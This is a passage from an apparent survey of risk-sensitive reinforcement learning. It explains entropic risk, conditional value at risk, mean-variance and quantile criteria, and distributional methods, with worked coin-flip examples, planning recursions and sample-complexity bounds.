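The same trick fails if we apply it directly to the Howard–Matheson recursion. With only one observed next state, −(1/λ) log exp(−λ[r + W(s′)]) equals r + W(s′). Averaging many such samples gives the ordinary mean, so the aversion to risk disappears.

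The solution is to learn the expectation before taking the logarithm. Let Z(s, a) be the lowest achievable value of E[exp(−λG)] after taking action a in state s. For a risk-averse agent without discounting, and with Z taken at the appropriate number of steps left,

Z(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(−λr(s, a, s′)) · min over a′ of Z(s′, a′)

The right side is now an ordinary mean, so the agent can move Z(s, a) towards exp(−λr) · min Z(s′, a′) after each step. Vivek Borkar's 2002 Q-learning algorithm for risk-sensitive control uses this kind of multiplicative recursion for processes that never end. Noorani and colleagues use a multiplicative Bellman equation as the basis for an actor-critic algorithm, which learns a policy and a value estimate together.

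An unbiased update can still need very many samples. Suppose a policy fails and returns 0 with probability e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000, and otherwise returns 100. The possibility of failure lowers the expected return by less than 0.005. But with λ = 0.1, it doubles E[exp(−λG)] and lowers the certainty equivalent from 100 to about 93. An agent that has tried the policy a thousand times has probably never seen the failure, so it probably overestimates the certainty equivalent by about 7. In general, a failure that loses a return of H has a noticeable effect on the criterion if its probability is e^(−λH), and the agent needs about e^(λH) attempts to see it once. A rare, very high return causes the same problem for a risk-seeking agent.

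Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, build their lower bound on examples of this type. They study processes with a fixed number of steps H and rewards between 0 and 1, where the agent learns by playing whole episodes. Fei and colleagues published the first guarantees for this setting in 2020. They bounded a model-free algorithm's total loss during learning, but the bound grew exponentially with |λ|H². A year later, Fei and colleagues reduced the exponent to |λ|H by working with exponentiated values. Essakine and Vernade instead bound the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy. Their upper and lower bounds both grow as e^(|λ|M), where M is the largest return possible in one episode. M can be much smaller than H. If a task of 1,000 steps has a return of at most 5, the factor is e^(5|λ|) instead of e^(1000|λ|).

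With discounting and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ). Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, studied nested risk in this setting, assuming that the learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. They proved that the number of samples needed grows as e^(|λ|/(1−γ)) for some problems, while their upper bound for their own algorithm grows as e^(2|λ|/(1−γ)). At λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, these factors are about 22,000 and 485 million.

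In October 2026, Bahrami and colleagues reduced the upper bound so that its exponential factor matches that of the lower bound. They kept the same algorithm, which estimates the transition probabilities from samples and then applies the nested recursion. The improvement comes from a tighter bound on the variance of exp(−λV), which uses the fact that this variance must be small whenever the mean of exp(−λV) is small. For learning values, the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds is a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 at γ = 0.9. They leave model-free algorithms for this setting to future work. Discounting makes the analysis harder because exponentiating the nested recursion raises the expectation to the power γ, so the recursion is no longer linear in the transition probabilities.

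The exponential is also unavoidable for a learner that has only a fixed set of past data. In *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) prove upper and lower bounds for this case with the same factor of e^(|λ|/(1−γ)).

These are worst-case results, and the exponential factor in them depends on the product of |λ| and the largest possible return. In the coin example, the product is 1.1 at λ = 0.1, so the factor is only about 3, yet the agent is already cautious enough to refuse the flip.

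## Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean of the worst α-fraction of returns, whereas an exponential-utility objective takes every possible return into account, however rare. At α = 1, CVaR equals the expected return, and as α falls towards 0, it approaches the worst possible return.

CVaR comes from finance, where it is also called expected shortfall or average value at risk. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) notes that such measures are treated as a gold standard in banking regulations. Some authors use α for the fraction of outcomes they leave out, so their α = 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05 here.

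For the coin flip between 11 and 0, the worst half of the outcomes are all zeros, so CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0. At α = 0.9, the worst 90% consists of the 50% that pay 0 and another 40% that pay 11. Their mean is 0.4 × 11 / 0.9 ≈ 4.89, so the agent takes the sure 5. At α = 0.95, the mean is about 5.21, so the agent takes the flip. The agent's choice switches at α = 11/12, or about 0.917.

Outcomes above the tail do not affect the conditional value at risk. At α = 0.5, a coin flip between 11 million and 0 is worth 0, so the agent would give it up for a penny.

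### Two other formulas

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is also the result of a maximisation:

CVaR_α(G) = max over b of { b − E[(b − G)₊] / α }

Here b is a threshold, and (b − G)₊ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below b (or 0 if it doesn't). Raising b slightly increases the first term by the same amount, and the second term, which is subtracted, by P(G < b)/α times that amount. The formula's value therefore increases with b until a fraction α of the returns lies below b. At that point the formula subtracts the average shortfall of the worst α-fraction from b, which leaves the mean of that fraction. For the flip at α = 0.9, the best threshold is 11, and the formula gives 11 − 5.5/0.9 ≈ 4.89.

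The other formula has an opponent, like the one in the previous section:

CVaR_α(G) = min over Q of E_Q[G], where Q may multiply no probability by more than 1/α

The opponent moves as much probability as it can to the worst outcomes. At α = 0.9 it can raise the probability of 0 from 50% to about 55.6%, which leaves 44.4% for 11 and again gives an expected return of 4.89. The entropic criterion penalizes every change the opponent makes but sets no cap, while CVaR sets a cap and doesn't penalize changes within it. Under both criteria, the opponent can't give any probability to an outcome that was impossible.

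### CVaR breaks independence

At α = 0.5, the sure 5 has a CVaR of 5 and the flip has a CVaR of 0, so the agent prefers the sure 5. Now suppose each option instead returns 20 with probability 0.5 and is otherwise unchanged.

| Lottery | Outcomes | Worst half | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 5, mixed with 20 | 5 (50%), 20 (50%) | 5 | 5 |
| Flip, mixed with 20 | 0 (25%), 11 (25%), 20 (50%) | 0 and 11 equally | 5.5 |

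The agent now prefers the flip. Both lotteries contain the same 50% chance of 20, which the independence axiom requires the agent to ignore when comparing them, so no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can represent these preferences.

CVaR violates independence because the threshold formula maximises over b separately for each lottery. If b were fixed, b − (b − x)₊/α would be an ordinary utility function of the return x, rising with slope 1/α up to b and flat beyond it, and an agent that maximised its expectation would satisfy independence. Any b from 0 to 11 is best for the flip alone, while any b from 11 to 20 is best once the 20 is mixed in.

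CVaR is also a form of Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, with the return as the utility and the risk function r(p) = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α). It therefore faces the main objection to her theory, which concerns choices made over time.

### A plan the agent abandons

The same numbers can be used in a two-step decision problem that starts with a fair coin toss. Heads pays 20 and ends the process, while tails offers a choice between the sure 5 and the flip. Before the toss, an agent with α = 0.5 plans to choose the flip, because that plan has a CVaR of 5.5, compared with 5 for the plan to take the sure 5.

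When the coin comes up tails, the agent finds that the flip has a CVaR of 0 and takes the 5, even though its plan had already accounted for tails. At the start, the tails branch made up the whole worst half of the outcomes, so the agent averaged over everything in that branch and was in effect risk-neutral there. Once it reaches the branch, it applies α = 0.5 again and considers only the worst half of the flip's outcomes.

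An agent that foresees its change of mind would value the problem at 5, and would give up as much as 0.5 in advance to be forced to gamble. Smith and Chapman call such problems time-inconsistent, because the best plan for the whole process may not be the best from a later state onward. Bellman's principle, which ordinary planning relies on, then does not hold for the original states.

If the designer cares about the return of the whole episode, the agent should follow the original plan, which it can do by remembering something about the past. Researchers have tried having the agent store either the remaining threshold or a changing risk level.

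### Planning with a threshold

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published the threshold method in 2011. The best CVaR is found by maximizing over policies and over a threshold b, in either order. A planner can therefore fix b, find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below b, and then search for the best b.

The shortfall depends on the total return, so the agent needs to know how much of the threshold remains. Call this x, and start it at b. After a reward r, the remaining threshold is (x − r)/γ, where the division by γ expresses it in the units of the next step. Write J(s, x) for the smallest expected shortfall from state s. Then

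J(s, x) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · γ · J(s′, (x − r(s, a, s′))/γ)

and when the process ends, J is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. This is an ordinary Bellman recursion on an enlarged state. The best CVaR from s is the maximum over b of b − J(s, b)/α.

For the two-step problem at α = 0.5, the calculation runs as follows.

| Threshold b | Expected shortfall after tails: sure 5 | Expected shortfall after tails: flip | Better choice | b − J/α |
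|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | sure 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | either | 5 |
| 11 | 6 | 5.5 | flip | 5.5 |
| 20 | 15 | 14.5 | flip | 5.5 |
| 25 | 20 | 19.5 | flip | 0.5 |

The planner picks a threshold between 11 and 20. The agent keeps that threshold when it reaches tails, so it takes the flip as planned. Smith and Chapman call the result a pre-commitment policy.

The last column stays at 5 between b = 5 and b = 10 before it rises again, so a search that only climbs uphill could stop too early. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) instead combines a grid of thresholds with a planner that tracks the whole distribution of returns. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues argue there that a grid is enough because the objective changes by at most one unit per unit of b. This bound holds only for α of at least ½. Above the best threshold, the objective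 can fall by up to 1/α − 1 per unit of b, so a small α needs a finer grid. They leave the range of the grid to be chosen case by case, but the best b lies between the lowest and highest possible returns, so a designer who knows those can use them as the range.

The main drawback is that x can take any real value, even when the original process has only a few states. Hau and colleagues report that many researchers have considered the method inefficient for this reason.

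The same enlarged state also works for a risk-seeking agent that maximises the mean of its best α-fraction of returns. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest this criterion for problems such as searching for new algorithms, where one exceptional solution is valuable and bad ones can be discarded. Such an agent can gain by randomising. At α = 0.5, it values a 20% chance of 10 (otherwise 0) at 4 and a sure 3 at 3, but it values a fair coin toss between the two at 4.4. A CVaR agent never gains this way, because a mixture's CVaR is at most the average of the CVaRs it combines.

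### Planning with a risk level

The opponent formula suggests storing a risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1 and is therefore easier to divide into a grid than a threshold. For a fixed policy, CVaR breaks down over the next state:

CVaR_α(G) = min over q of Σ q(s′) · CVaR_α′(G from s′), with α′ = α · q(s′)/P(s′)

Here G from s′ includes the reward for reaching s′. The opponent chooses the next-state probabilities q, with each q(s′) at most P(s′)/α. If q(s′) equals this maximum, then α′ = 1 and the rest of the return counts at its mean. In the two-step problem, the opponent gives tails probability 1, so the level there rises from 0.5 to 1 and the flip counts as 5.5, as in the original plan.

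In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues turned this formula into a planning method. They added the risk level to the state and let the agent choose the best action for each pair of state and risk level. Many later algorithms built on this method, including some used in motion planning for automated vehicles.

Hau and colleagues showed that the method of Chow and colleagues can fail however fine the grid is. The method lets the agent choose its action after seeing q, whereas the correct calculation fixes the policy first and then lets the opponent choose the worst q for it. Letting the agent see q first can make the result look better than it should, but never worse.

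This happens in the two-step problem if heads yields 8 instead of 20, with α still 0.5. The level after tails then equals the opponent's weight on tails.

| Opponent's weight on tails | Value if the agent takes the sure 5 | Value if the agent takes the flip | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 11/12 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Against the opponent's best reply, the sure 5 is worth 5 and the flip is worth 4, so the best policy has a CVaR of 5. But the method takes the smallest entry in the last column and gives 5.25, which no policy achieves. The two actions are tied at the weight for that entry, so the method may well pick the flip. The gap is larger in the counterexample of Hau and colleagues, where the best CVaR is 0 and the method gives 4.

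Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to policies whose actions depend on the risk level. Finding such a policy's true CVaR may require the opponent to reach a state at a risk level where the policy would take a different action. The calculation can't represent that opponent, so it misses the worst case. It does give the exact value of a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level, which may be why the error went unnoticed for years.

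Godbout and Durand also examine a version of the counterexample with three actions in one state. Starting from α = 0.5, the method takes the second action, although the third has a higher CVaR. The best action is the second for a starting level of 0.25, the third for 0.5 and the first for 0.75, yet all three optimal plans reach the state with a level of 0.5. A policy that depends only on the state and the level therefore cannot be optimal for all three starting levels, whatever algorithm is used to find it.

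They recommend training a separate policy for each starting level, and say the threshold method has the same limitation. With exact planning, however, J doesn't depend on α, so a planner that has computed J for every threshold can find the best policy for any level by repeating only the final search over b.

### Nested CVaR

A designer can avoid time inconsistency altogether by applying CVaR at every step. When the reward depends only on the current state and action, the recursion is

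V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · CVaR_α[V(s′)] }

As with nested entropic risk, the agent needs no memory and never departs from its plan. In the original two-step problem, a nested agent with α = 0.5 values both the whole problem and the tails branch at 5, and takes the sure 5 when it reaches that branch.

Nesting makes the agent far more cautious than static CVaR does at the same α. Suppose that ten fair coins are tossed in sequence and each pays 11 or 0. The mean total is 55, and the worst half of the totals has a mean of about 41.5, which is the static CVaR at α = 0.5. The nested CVaR is 0, so the agent would prefer any guaranteed positive payment to all ten coins. At each toss it keeps only the worst half of what follows, and after ten tosses it has kept only the one sequence in 1,024 in which every coin pays 0. A designer who wants moderate caution over a long process therefore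 needs an α close to 1, and the right value depends on how many chance events the process contains.

### Optimized certainty equivalents

CVaR and the entropic criterion belong to one family, which Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle named optimized certainty equivalents. Take a concave function u that never decreases, with u(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at 0 (if u has a kink there, 1 must lie between the slopes on the two sides). The optimized certainty equivalent of G is

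max over b of { b + E[u(G − b)] }

One can read b as the amount an agent spends now, before receiving an uncertain income G, and u as the value of what is left over or owed. The result is never above the mean of G.

| u(t) | Optimized certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| t | expected return |
| −(−t)₊/α | CVaR at level α |
| (1 − exp(−λt))/λ | entropic criterion |
| 0 for t ≥ 0, minus infinity for t < 0 | worst possible return |

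For the entropic criterion, setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives E[exp(−λ(G − b))] = 1. The best b is then the entropic value, and the term with u is zero. Mortensen and Talebi also list the mean minus half the variance, for which u(t) is t − t²/2 up to t = 1 and constant after that. This u gives the mean minus half the variance only if the return never exceeds its mean by more than 1.

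When b is fixed, every member of the family is an expected utility, so the same kind of planning works for all the static versions as for CVaR. The agent tracks its running total (and, with discounting, possibly the time step), and the planner searches over b at the end.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, avoid the extra memory by applying the risk measure to single rewards. They calculate the CVaR of the reward at a randomly drawn step of the policy, with discounting making later steps less likely to be drawn. For a fixed b, the agent maximises an ordinary sum of modified rewards b − (b − r)₊/α. A standard algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) can do this, while an outer loop adjusts b. The method handles constraints, such as a limit on the risk of hitting walls, by giving each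 one a weight that the outer loop also adjusts. In experiments on standard benchmarks, it reduced violations of the risk constraints.

This criterion depends only on the distribution of single rewards, so it does not measure risk in the total. In both the "both or neither" lottery and the "exactly one" lottery, half of the single rewards are 1 and half are 0, so the two score the same. The criterion also penalises uneven rewards when they are certain. With equal weight on two days and α = 0.5, guaranteed payments of 5 and 5 score 5 per step, while guaranteed payments of 10 and 0 score 0. The criterion suits a designer who wants every step to be acceptable, but not one who worries about the final sum.

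### How many samples nested CVaR needs

Learning under nested CVaR requires much less data than the exponential bounds for entropic risk would suggest, because the opponent can multiply a probability by at most 1/α. Under the entropic criterion, this factor can grow exponentially with the range of possible returns.

The known bounds are on the number of samples a learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best. They apply to the same setting as the bounds for nested entropic risk, with a simulator and rewards between 0 and 1. Apart from logarithmic terms, they are all proportional to the number of state-action pairs divided by ε², and they differ in the remaining factor. Deng, Khan and Zou proved an upper and a lower bound in 2025, and Mortensen and Talebi proved another pair in 2026.

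| Bound | Remaining factor | At γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 | At γ = 0.9, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, Deng and colleagues | 1/((1 − γ)⁴α²) | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Upper, Mortensen and Talebi | 1/((1 − γ)⁶α²) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Lower, Deng and colleagues | (1 − γα)/((1 − γ)⁴α) | 91,000 | 10 million |
| Lower, Mortensen and Talebi | 1/((1 − γ)²α²) | 10,000 | 100 million |

Mortensen and Talebi's upper bound is weaker because their algorithm and proof cover all optimized certainty equivalents, not just CVaR. The algorithm extends the one they used for nested entropic risk. Their lower bound improves on the earlier one only when α is very small, below about 1% at γ = 0.9 if constants are ignored. But it does establish that the number of samples needed grows as 1/α² as the tail shrinks, which matches the upper bounds in α. How this number depends on the discount factor for small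 α remains open.

They also prove that some members of the family are impossible to learn with any guarantee. If u is minus infinity anywhere, as it is when the objective is the worst possible return, no number of samples is enough for every problem. A disaster with a probability of one in a billion lowers the worst case as much as a likely one, but a learner that has drawn a million samples has almost certainly not seen it. The impossibility holds for static risk too. It does not apply to CVaR at any α above 0, because a disaster that rare makes up only a small part of the tail.

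## Mean-variance and quantile criteria

An optimized certainty equivalent never ranks a sure 0 above a gamble that cannot lose, because its function u never decreases. The most familiar measure of risk lacks this property. In 1952 Harry Markowitz proposed choosing investments by the mean and the variance of what they pay, and the mean-variance criterion applies his idea to the return of a policy:

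E[G] − β·Var(G), with β above 0

### Turning down a free lottery

The coin flip between 11 and 0 scores 5.5 − 30.25β. When β is above 2/11, or about 0.18, the score is negative and the agent prefers a sure 0, even though the flip can never pay less than 0. For any positive β, an even chance of x or 0 scores below 0 once x exceeds 2/β, because variance penalises returns above the mean as much as returns equally far below it.

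The mean-standard-deviation criterion, E[G] − c·√Var(G), measures spread in the same units as the return. An agent using it refuses the flip when c is above 1. The size of the stakes doesn't affect this decision, but a low chance of winning can. At c = 0.2, the agent turns down any free lottery with a single prize and a chance of winning below about 3.8%.

If the return has a normal distribution, the mean-variance criterion equals the entropic criterion with λ = 2β. The anomaly then cannot arise, because a normally distributed gamble can always lose. In *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012) defend variance on the practical ground that people seem to find it easier to use than λ. They also consider maximizing the mean while keeping the variance below a limit, and maximizing the Sharpe ratio, the mean divided by the standard deviation, which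 mutual funds report every year.

### Evaluating a policy is easy, choosing one is hard

In 1982 Sobel published a recursion for the variance of a fixed policy's return. Write v(s) for the policy's expected return from state s and ψ(s) for the variance. Then

ψ(s) = Var[r + γv(s′)] + γ²·E[ψ(s′)]

The first term is the variance that the next step causes, including the differences between the expected returns of the possible next states. The second is the average variance still to come. *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ma and Yu, 2018) writes the recursion as a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve directly. *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2013) shows how to estimate the variance from samples instead.

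Adding a maximum over actions, as Bellman did for the mean, can fail to find the best plan. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets nothing or may choose between a sure 5 and a sure 11, and let β be 0.15. Planning to take the 5 gives a mean of 2.5, a variance of 6.25 and a score of 1.56. Planning to take the 11 gives a mean of 5.5, a variance of 30.25 and a score of 0.96. The best plan is to take the 5, but an agent that reached the choice and started afresh would take the 11.

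Bellman's method relies on monotonicity, meaning that improving what follows one outcome never makes the whole plan worse. This property fails here because improving the good branch widens its distance from the bad one, which raises the first term of Sobel's recursion. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, identify this failure as the main reason the criterion is hard to optimise. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, add that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses later to keep the variance small, much like the agent that offset an early draw.

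Mannor and Tsitsiklis also proved that deciding whether any policy reaches a given mean without exceeding a given variance is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for the general problem is therefore unlikely to exist, because it would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers, such as 3, 5 and 8, can be split into two groups with equal sums. In the corresponding decision process, a fair coin flip either ends the process with a total of 0 or sends the agent through the numbers one at a time. At each number, the agent chooses to gain or lose that amount. The variance of the total is zero only if the gains and losses cancel, so a policy with zero variance exists only if the list can be split equally. The same process makes the penalised score E[G] − β·Var(G) hard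 to maximise, because for β above 2 the best score is 0 if an equal split exists and negative otherwise.

The problem in this proof is hard because the rewards can add up to many different totals. The difficulty does not come from learning or complicated randomness, since the agent knows the model completely and faces a single coin toss. When the rewards are whole numbers of modest size, there are few possible totals, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms that approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance by adding the running total to the state. The problem stays hard even with small rewards if the policy may depend only on the time and the original state.

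When the designer limits the variance, the agent can gain by randomising. In one of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, one action gives a reward of exactly 0, another gives a reward with a mean and a variance of 1, and the variance may not exceed ½. Without randomising, the agent must choose the first action and get 0. If it chooses the second action 29% of the time, it stays within the limit and gets 0.29 on average. Under the penalised score, randomising never helps, because the variance of a mixture of policies is at least the average of their variances.

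### Guessing the mean first

The planning trick that worked for CVaR also works here. For any number y, E[(G − y)²] is at least the variance, and the two are equal when y is the mean. The best mean-variance score is therefore

max over y and over policies of E[G − β(G − y)²]

For a fixed y, this is the expectation of an ordinary utility function of the return, so a planner that tracks the running total can maximise it. The utility peaks at y + 1/(2β) and falls beyond it. In the example with 5 and 11, the best plan has a mean of 2.5, so the peak is at about 5.8, and a return of 11 is past it.

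Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, alternate between the two maximisations. They set y to the mean of the current policy, find the best policy for that y, and repeat until nothing changes. They prove that this procedure ends after finitely many rounds at a local optimum, which may not be the global one. If it starts with the plan to take the 11, then y is 5.5 and the utility peaks at about 8.8, which is closer to 11 than to 5. The plan therefore does not change, and the procedure stops at a score of 0.96 instead of 1.56. In Xia and Yu's tests, it found the global optimum for portfolio selection and queue control, but only local optima for inventory management.

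### Following the gradient

A policy-gradient method repeatedly adjusts the policy's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, in small steps in the direction that improves the objective. Tamar and colleagues used this approach for objectives that include variance because it needs no Bellman equation for choosing actions.

The variance contains the square of the mean, and the gradient of (E[G])² is 2·E[G] times the gradient of E[G]. Estimating both factors from the same trajectories biases their product. Luo and colleagues explain that the learner can avoid this bias by double sampling, which uses a separate set of trajectories for each factor. Tamar and colleagues instead keep running estimates of the mean and the variance that change faster than the policy does. With both methods, the rest of the gradient contains the square of the return, which makes the estimates very noisy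 when returns are large.

These methods do aim at the true variance of the return, but they find only a local optimum among the policies that the parameters can express. In the example, suppose the policy takes the 11 with probability q. At β = 0.15, the score falls as q rises to about 0.72 and then increases, so a learner that starts at q = 0.8 will climb to the worse plan.

### Penalising the variance of single rewards

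Another group of methods replaces the variance of the return with the variance of the reward R at a randomly drawn step, much as Lee and colleagues applied CVaR to single rewards. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, call this quantity reward volatility. They prove that

Var(G) ≤ Var(R) / (1 − γ)²

so a low reward volatility guarantees a low variance of the return. The converse is false, and the bound can be very loose. When nothing is random, the return has no variance at all, but the reward volatility is positive unless every reward is the same.

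The advantage is that the problem becomes almost standard. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, hold y at the current policy's mean reward per step and train on the modified reward

r − βr² + 2βry

Then they update y and train again. Any ordinary algorithm can do the training, including those that reuse old data. In tests on simulated robots, their version outperformed earlier mean-variance methods on a risk-aware measure.

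Bisi and colleagues consider it a strength that such an objective penalises uneven rewards even when nothing is random. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two deterministic routes, and the route with the slightly higher return begins with a reward of −10. The mean-variance criterion always chooses that route, while theirs may choose the other. They have in mind a bank that must monitor its profits daily, so a bad day matters even if the year ends well.

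Penalizing the variance of single rewards is a defect for a designer who cares about the total return. Luo and colleagues use a maze in which each step costs 1 and a safe route always leads to the goal. Raising the goal's reward from 10 to 20 leaves the variance of the return on that route at zero but raises the variance of the single rewards from 10 to about 36. The modified reward for reaching the goal can also become negative. With β = 0.1 and a mean reward of −1 per step, a goal worth 20 becomes 20 − 40 − 4 = −24. In their experiments, the modification prevented the agent from reaching the goal.

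Luo and colleagues propose a different measure of spread, the Gini deviation, which is half the expected distance between two independent draws of the return, or 2.75 for the coin flip. The mean minus the Gini deviation is the expected value of the worse of the two draws. This value is also 2.75 for the coin flip, and it cannot be negative for a free lottery. It equals Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p² and the return as the utility. A designer can therefore penalise spread without the anomaly, as long as the weight on the Gini deviation is at most 1.

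### Quantiles

Value at risk at level α is the return at the upper edge of the worst α-fraction. Formally, it is the α-quantile of the return:

q_α(G) = the smallest x for which P(G ≤ x) is at least α

The median is the quantile at α = 0.5. The flip's quantile is 0 if α is at most 0.5, and 11 if α is higher. An agent with α = 0.5 therefore takes the sure 5, and an agent with α = 0.6 takes the flip.

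Neither choice would change if the prize were 6 or 11 million instead of 11, because only the order of the returns matters. For any strictly increasing function f of finitely many possible returns,

q_α(f(G)) = f(q_α(G))

Under the quantile criterion, replacing the return with its square root, exponential or cube therefore does not change the ranking of policies. The ranking can change if the transformation is applied to each reward instead of the complete return, because this can reorder the totals. The quantile criterion is ordinal, and α alone determines the attitude to risk. Expected utility uses cardinal information, such as how far the utility of 5 lies between the utilities of 0 and 11.

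An ordinal criterion suits a designer who can rank outcomes but cannot say how much better one is than another, but it ignores how large the losses in the tail are. At α = 0.1, a gamble with a 9% chance of losing a million and a 91% chance of winning 1 has a quantile of 1, so the agent prefers it to a sure 0.9. The criterion also violates independence. At α = 0.5, mixing the sure 5 and the flip each with an even chance of 20, as in the CVaR example, gives quantiles of 5 and 11, so the agent switches from the sure 5 to the flip.

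Charles Manski studied quantile maximisation as a model of choice in 1988. Christopher Chambers later characterised quantiles by axioms that include invariance under increasing functions. Marzena Rostek derived quantile maximisation from preferences over acts, without assuming given probabilities.

For planning, Ma and Yu distinguish two problems, following earlier work by Filar and colleagues. One fixes the probability and looks for the highest threshold, which is the quantile criterion. The other fixes a threshold and maximises the probability of exceeding it. This second objective is an expected utility, with utility 1 above the threshold and 0 otherwise, so a planner that tracks the running total can handle it. Repeating the calculation for different thresholds then solves the first problem too. Hau and colleagues, who showed that storing a risk level can fail for CVaR, proved that the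 corresponding method is exact for quantiles. For learning without a model, Hugo Gilbert and Paul Weng published a quantile algorithm in 2016 and tested it on a model of the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*

### Bending probabilities instead of outcomes

Rank-dependent objectives, such as Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, bend the probabilities according to where each outcome stands in the order from worst to best. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, apply a weight function w to P, the probability of a return no higher than a given one. With the return itself as the utility, several criteria differ only in w:

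| Criterion | Weight w(P) |
|---|---|
| Expected return | P |
| CVaR at level α | P/α up to P = α, then 1 |
| Quantile at level α | 0 below P = α, then 1 |
| Mean minus Gini deviation | 1 − (1 − P)² |

Since w never decreases, an agent using any of these criteria never rejects a free lottery. To train an agent, Markowitz and colleagues sort a batch of episodes by return and weight each one's contribution to the policy gradient by the slope of w at its rank. In simulated navigation tasks, moderately pessimistic weights, which emphasise the worst episodes, lowered the costs of accidents and raised the total reward. The researchers attribute these improvements partly to better exploration.

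Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, transforms both outcomes and probabilities to describe how people choose. People compare outcomes with a reference point, and losses weigh more than twice as much as equal gains. Utility is concave for gains and convex for losses, and people overweight rare extreme outcomes. With the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated and a reference point of 0, the flip between 11 and 0 is worth about 4.1 to a person, who therefore takes the sure 5. Yet a 1% chance of 550, which has the same mean as the flip, is worth about 20 to the same person.

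In reinforcement learning, the reference point and probability weighting apply to the total reward. Lepel and Barakat (2025), in *A Prospect-Theoretic Policy Gradient Algorithm for Behavioral Alignment in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this objective has no Bellman equation and prove that an optimal policy may need to randomise even if it can remember the whole history. Without probability weighting, an optimal policy can ignore past reward if the utility is linear or exponential, but adding the weighting removes this guarantee for exponential utility.

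## Distributional reinforcement learning and which criteria planning can optimise

CVaR, quantiles and the Gini deviation all depend on the distribution of the return, but an ordinary agent learns only the mean. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the whole distribution, so it can calculate any of these criteria for its current policy. Finding the best policy under a criterion is a separate problem, and knowing the distribution helps with it much less than one might expect.

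### The distributional Bellman equation

Write G(s, a) for the random return of an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows a fixed policy. The distributional Bellman equation states that

G(s, a) has the same distribution as r(s, a, s′) + γG(s′, a′)

where s′ is the random next state and a′ is the action that the policy takes there. To apply it, take the distribution of returns from each possible next state, shrink it by γ, shift it by the reward, and mix the results according to the probabilities of the next states. Taking the mean of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation for a fixed policy.

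For example, the right door in the section on exponential utility has a 40% chance of paying 12 and then offering a choice between a sure 5 and the coin flip, and otherwise pays nothing. If the policy takes the flip, shifting the flip's returns of 0 and 11 by 12 gives 12 and 23. Mixing in the 60% chance of nothing gives 0 with probability 60%, 12 with probability 20% and 23 with probability 20%. The mean is 7, the median is 0, and the CVaR at α = 0.7 is about 1.7.

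The number of possible returns can double with every step, so after 30 steps there may be a billion of them. Agents therefore store an approximation of the return distribution, and two kinds are common.

The categorical method, which Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2017, fixes a grid of possible returns and learns a probability for each. When a return falls between two grid points, the method splits its probability between them so that the mean stays the same. With a grid of 0, 10, 20 and 30, the method moves most of the probability of the right door's return of 12 to 10 and the rest to 20. The mean is still 7, but the variance rises from 85.6 to 93.

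The quantile method of Dabney and colleagues instead gives K possible returns an equal probability of 1/K and learns their values. With K = 4, it represents the right door by 0, 0, 12 and 23, whose mean is 8.75 instead of the true 7. In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) built a five-state process in which both the categorical and quantile methods make a risk-neutral agent choose the worse action. The quantile method fails because it misses the tail of one distribution, and the categorical method fails because some returns lie outside its grid.

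### Which criteria have their own recursion

An agent can compute its mean return without tracking the rest of the return distribution. Rowland and colleagues ask which other statistics have this property. They call a set of statistics Bellman closed if a formula that works in every decision process can compute their values at one state from the rewards and the values of the same statistics at the next states. This definition applies only to evaluating a fixed policy.

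The second moment is not closed by itself, because

E[(r + γG′)²] = r² + 2γr·E[G′] + γ²·E[G′²]

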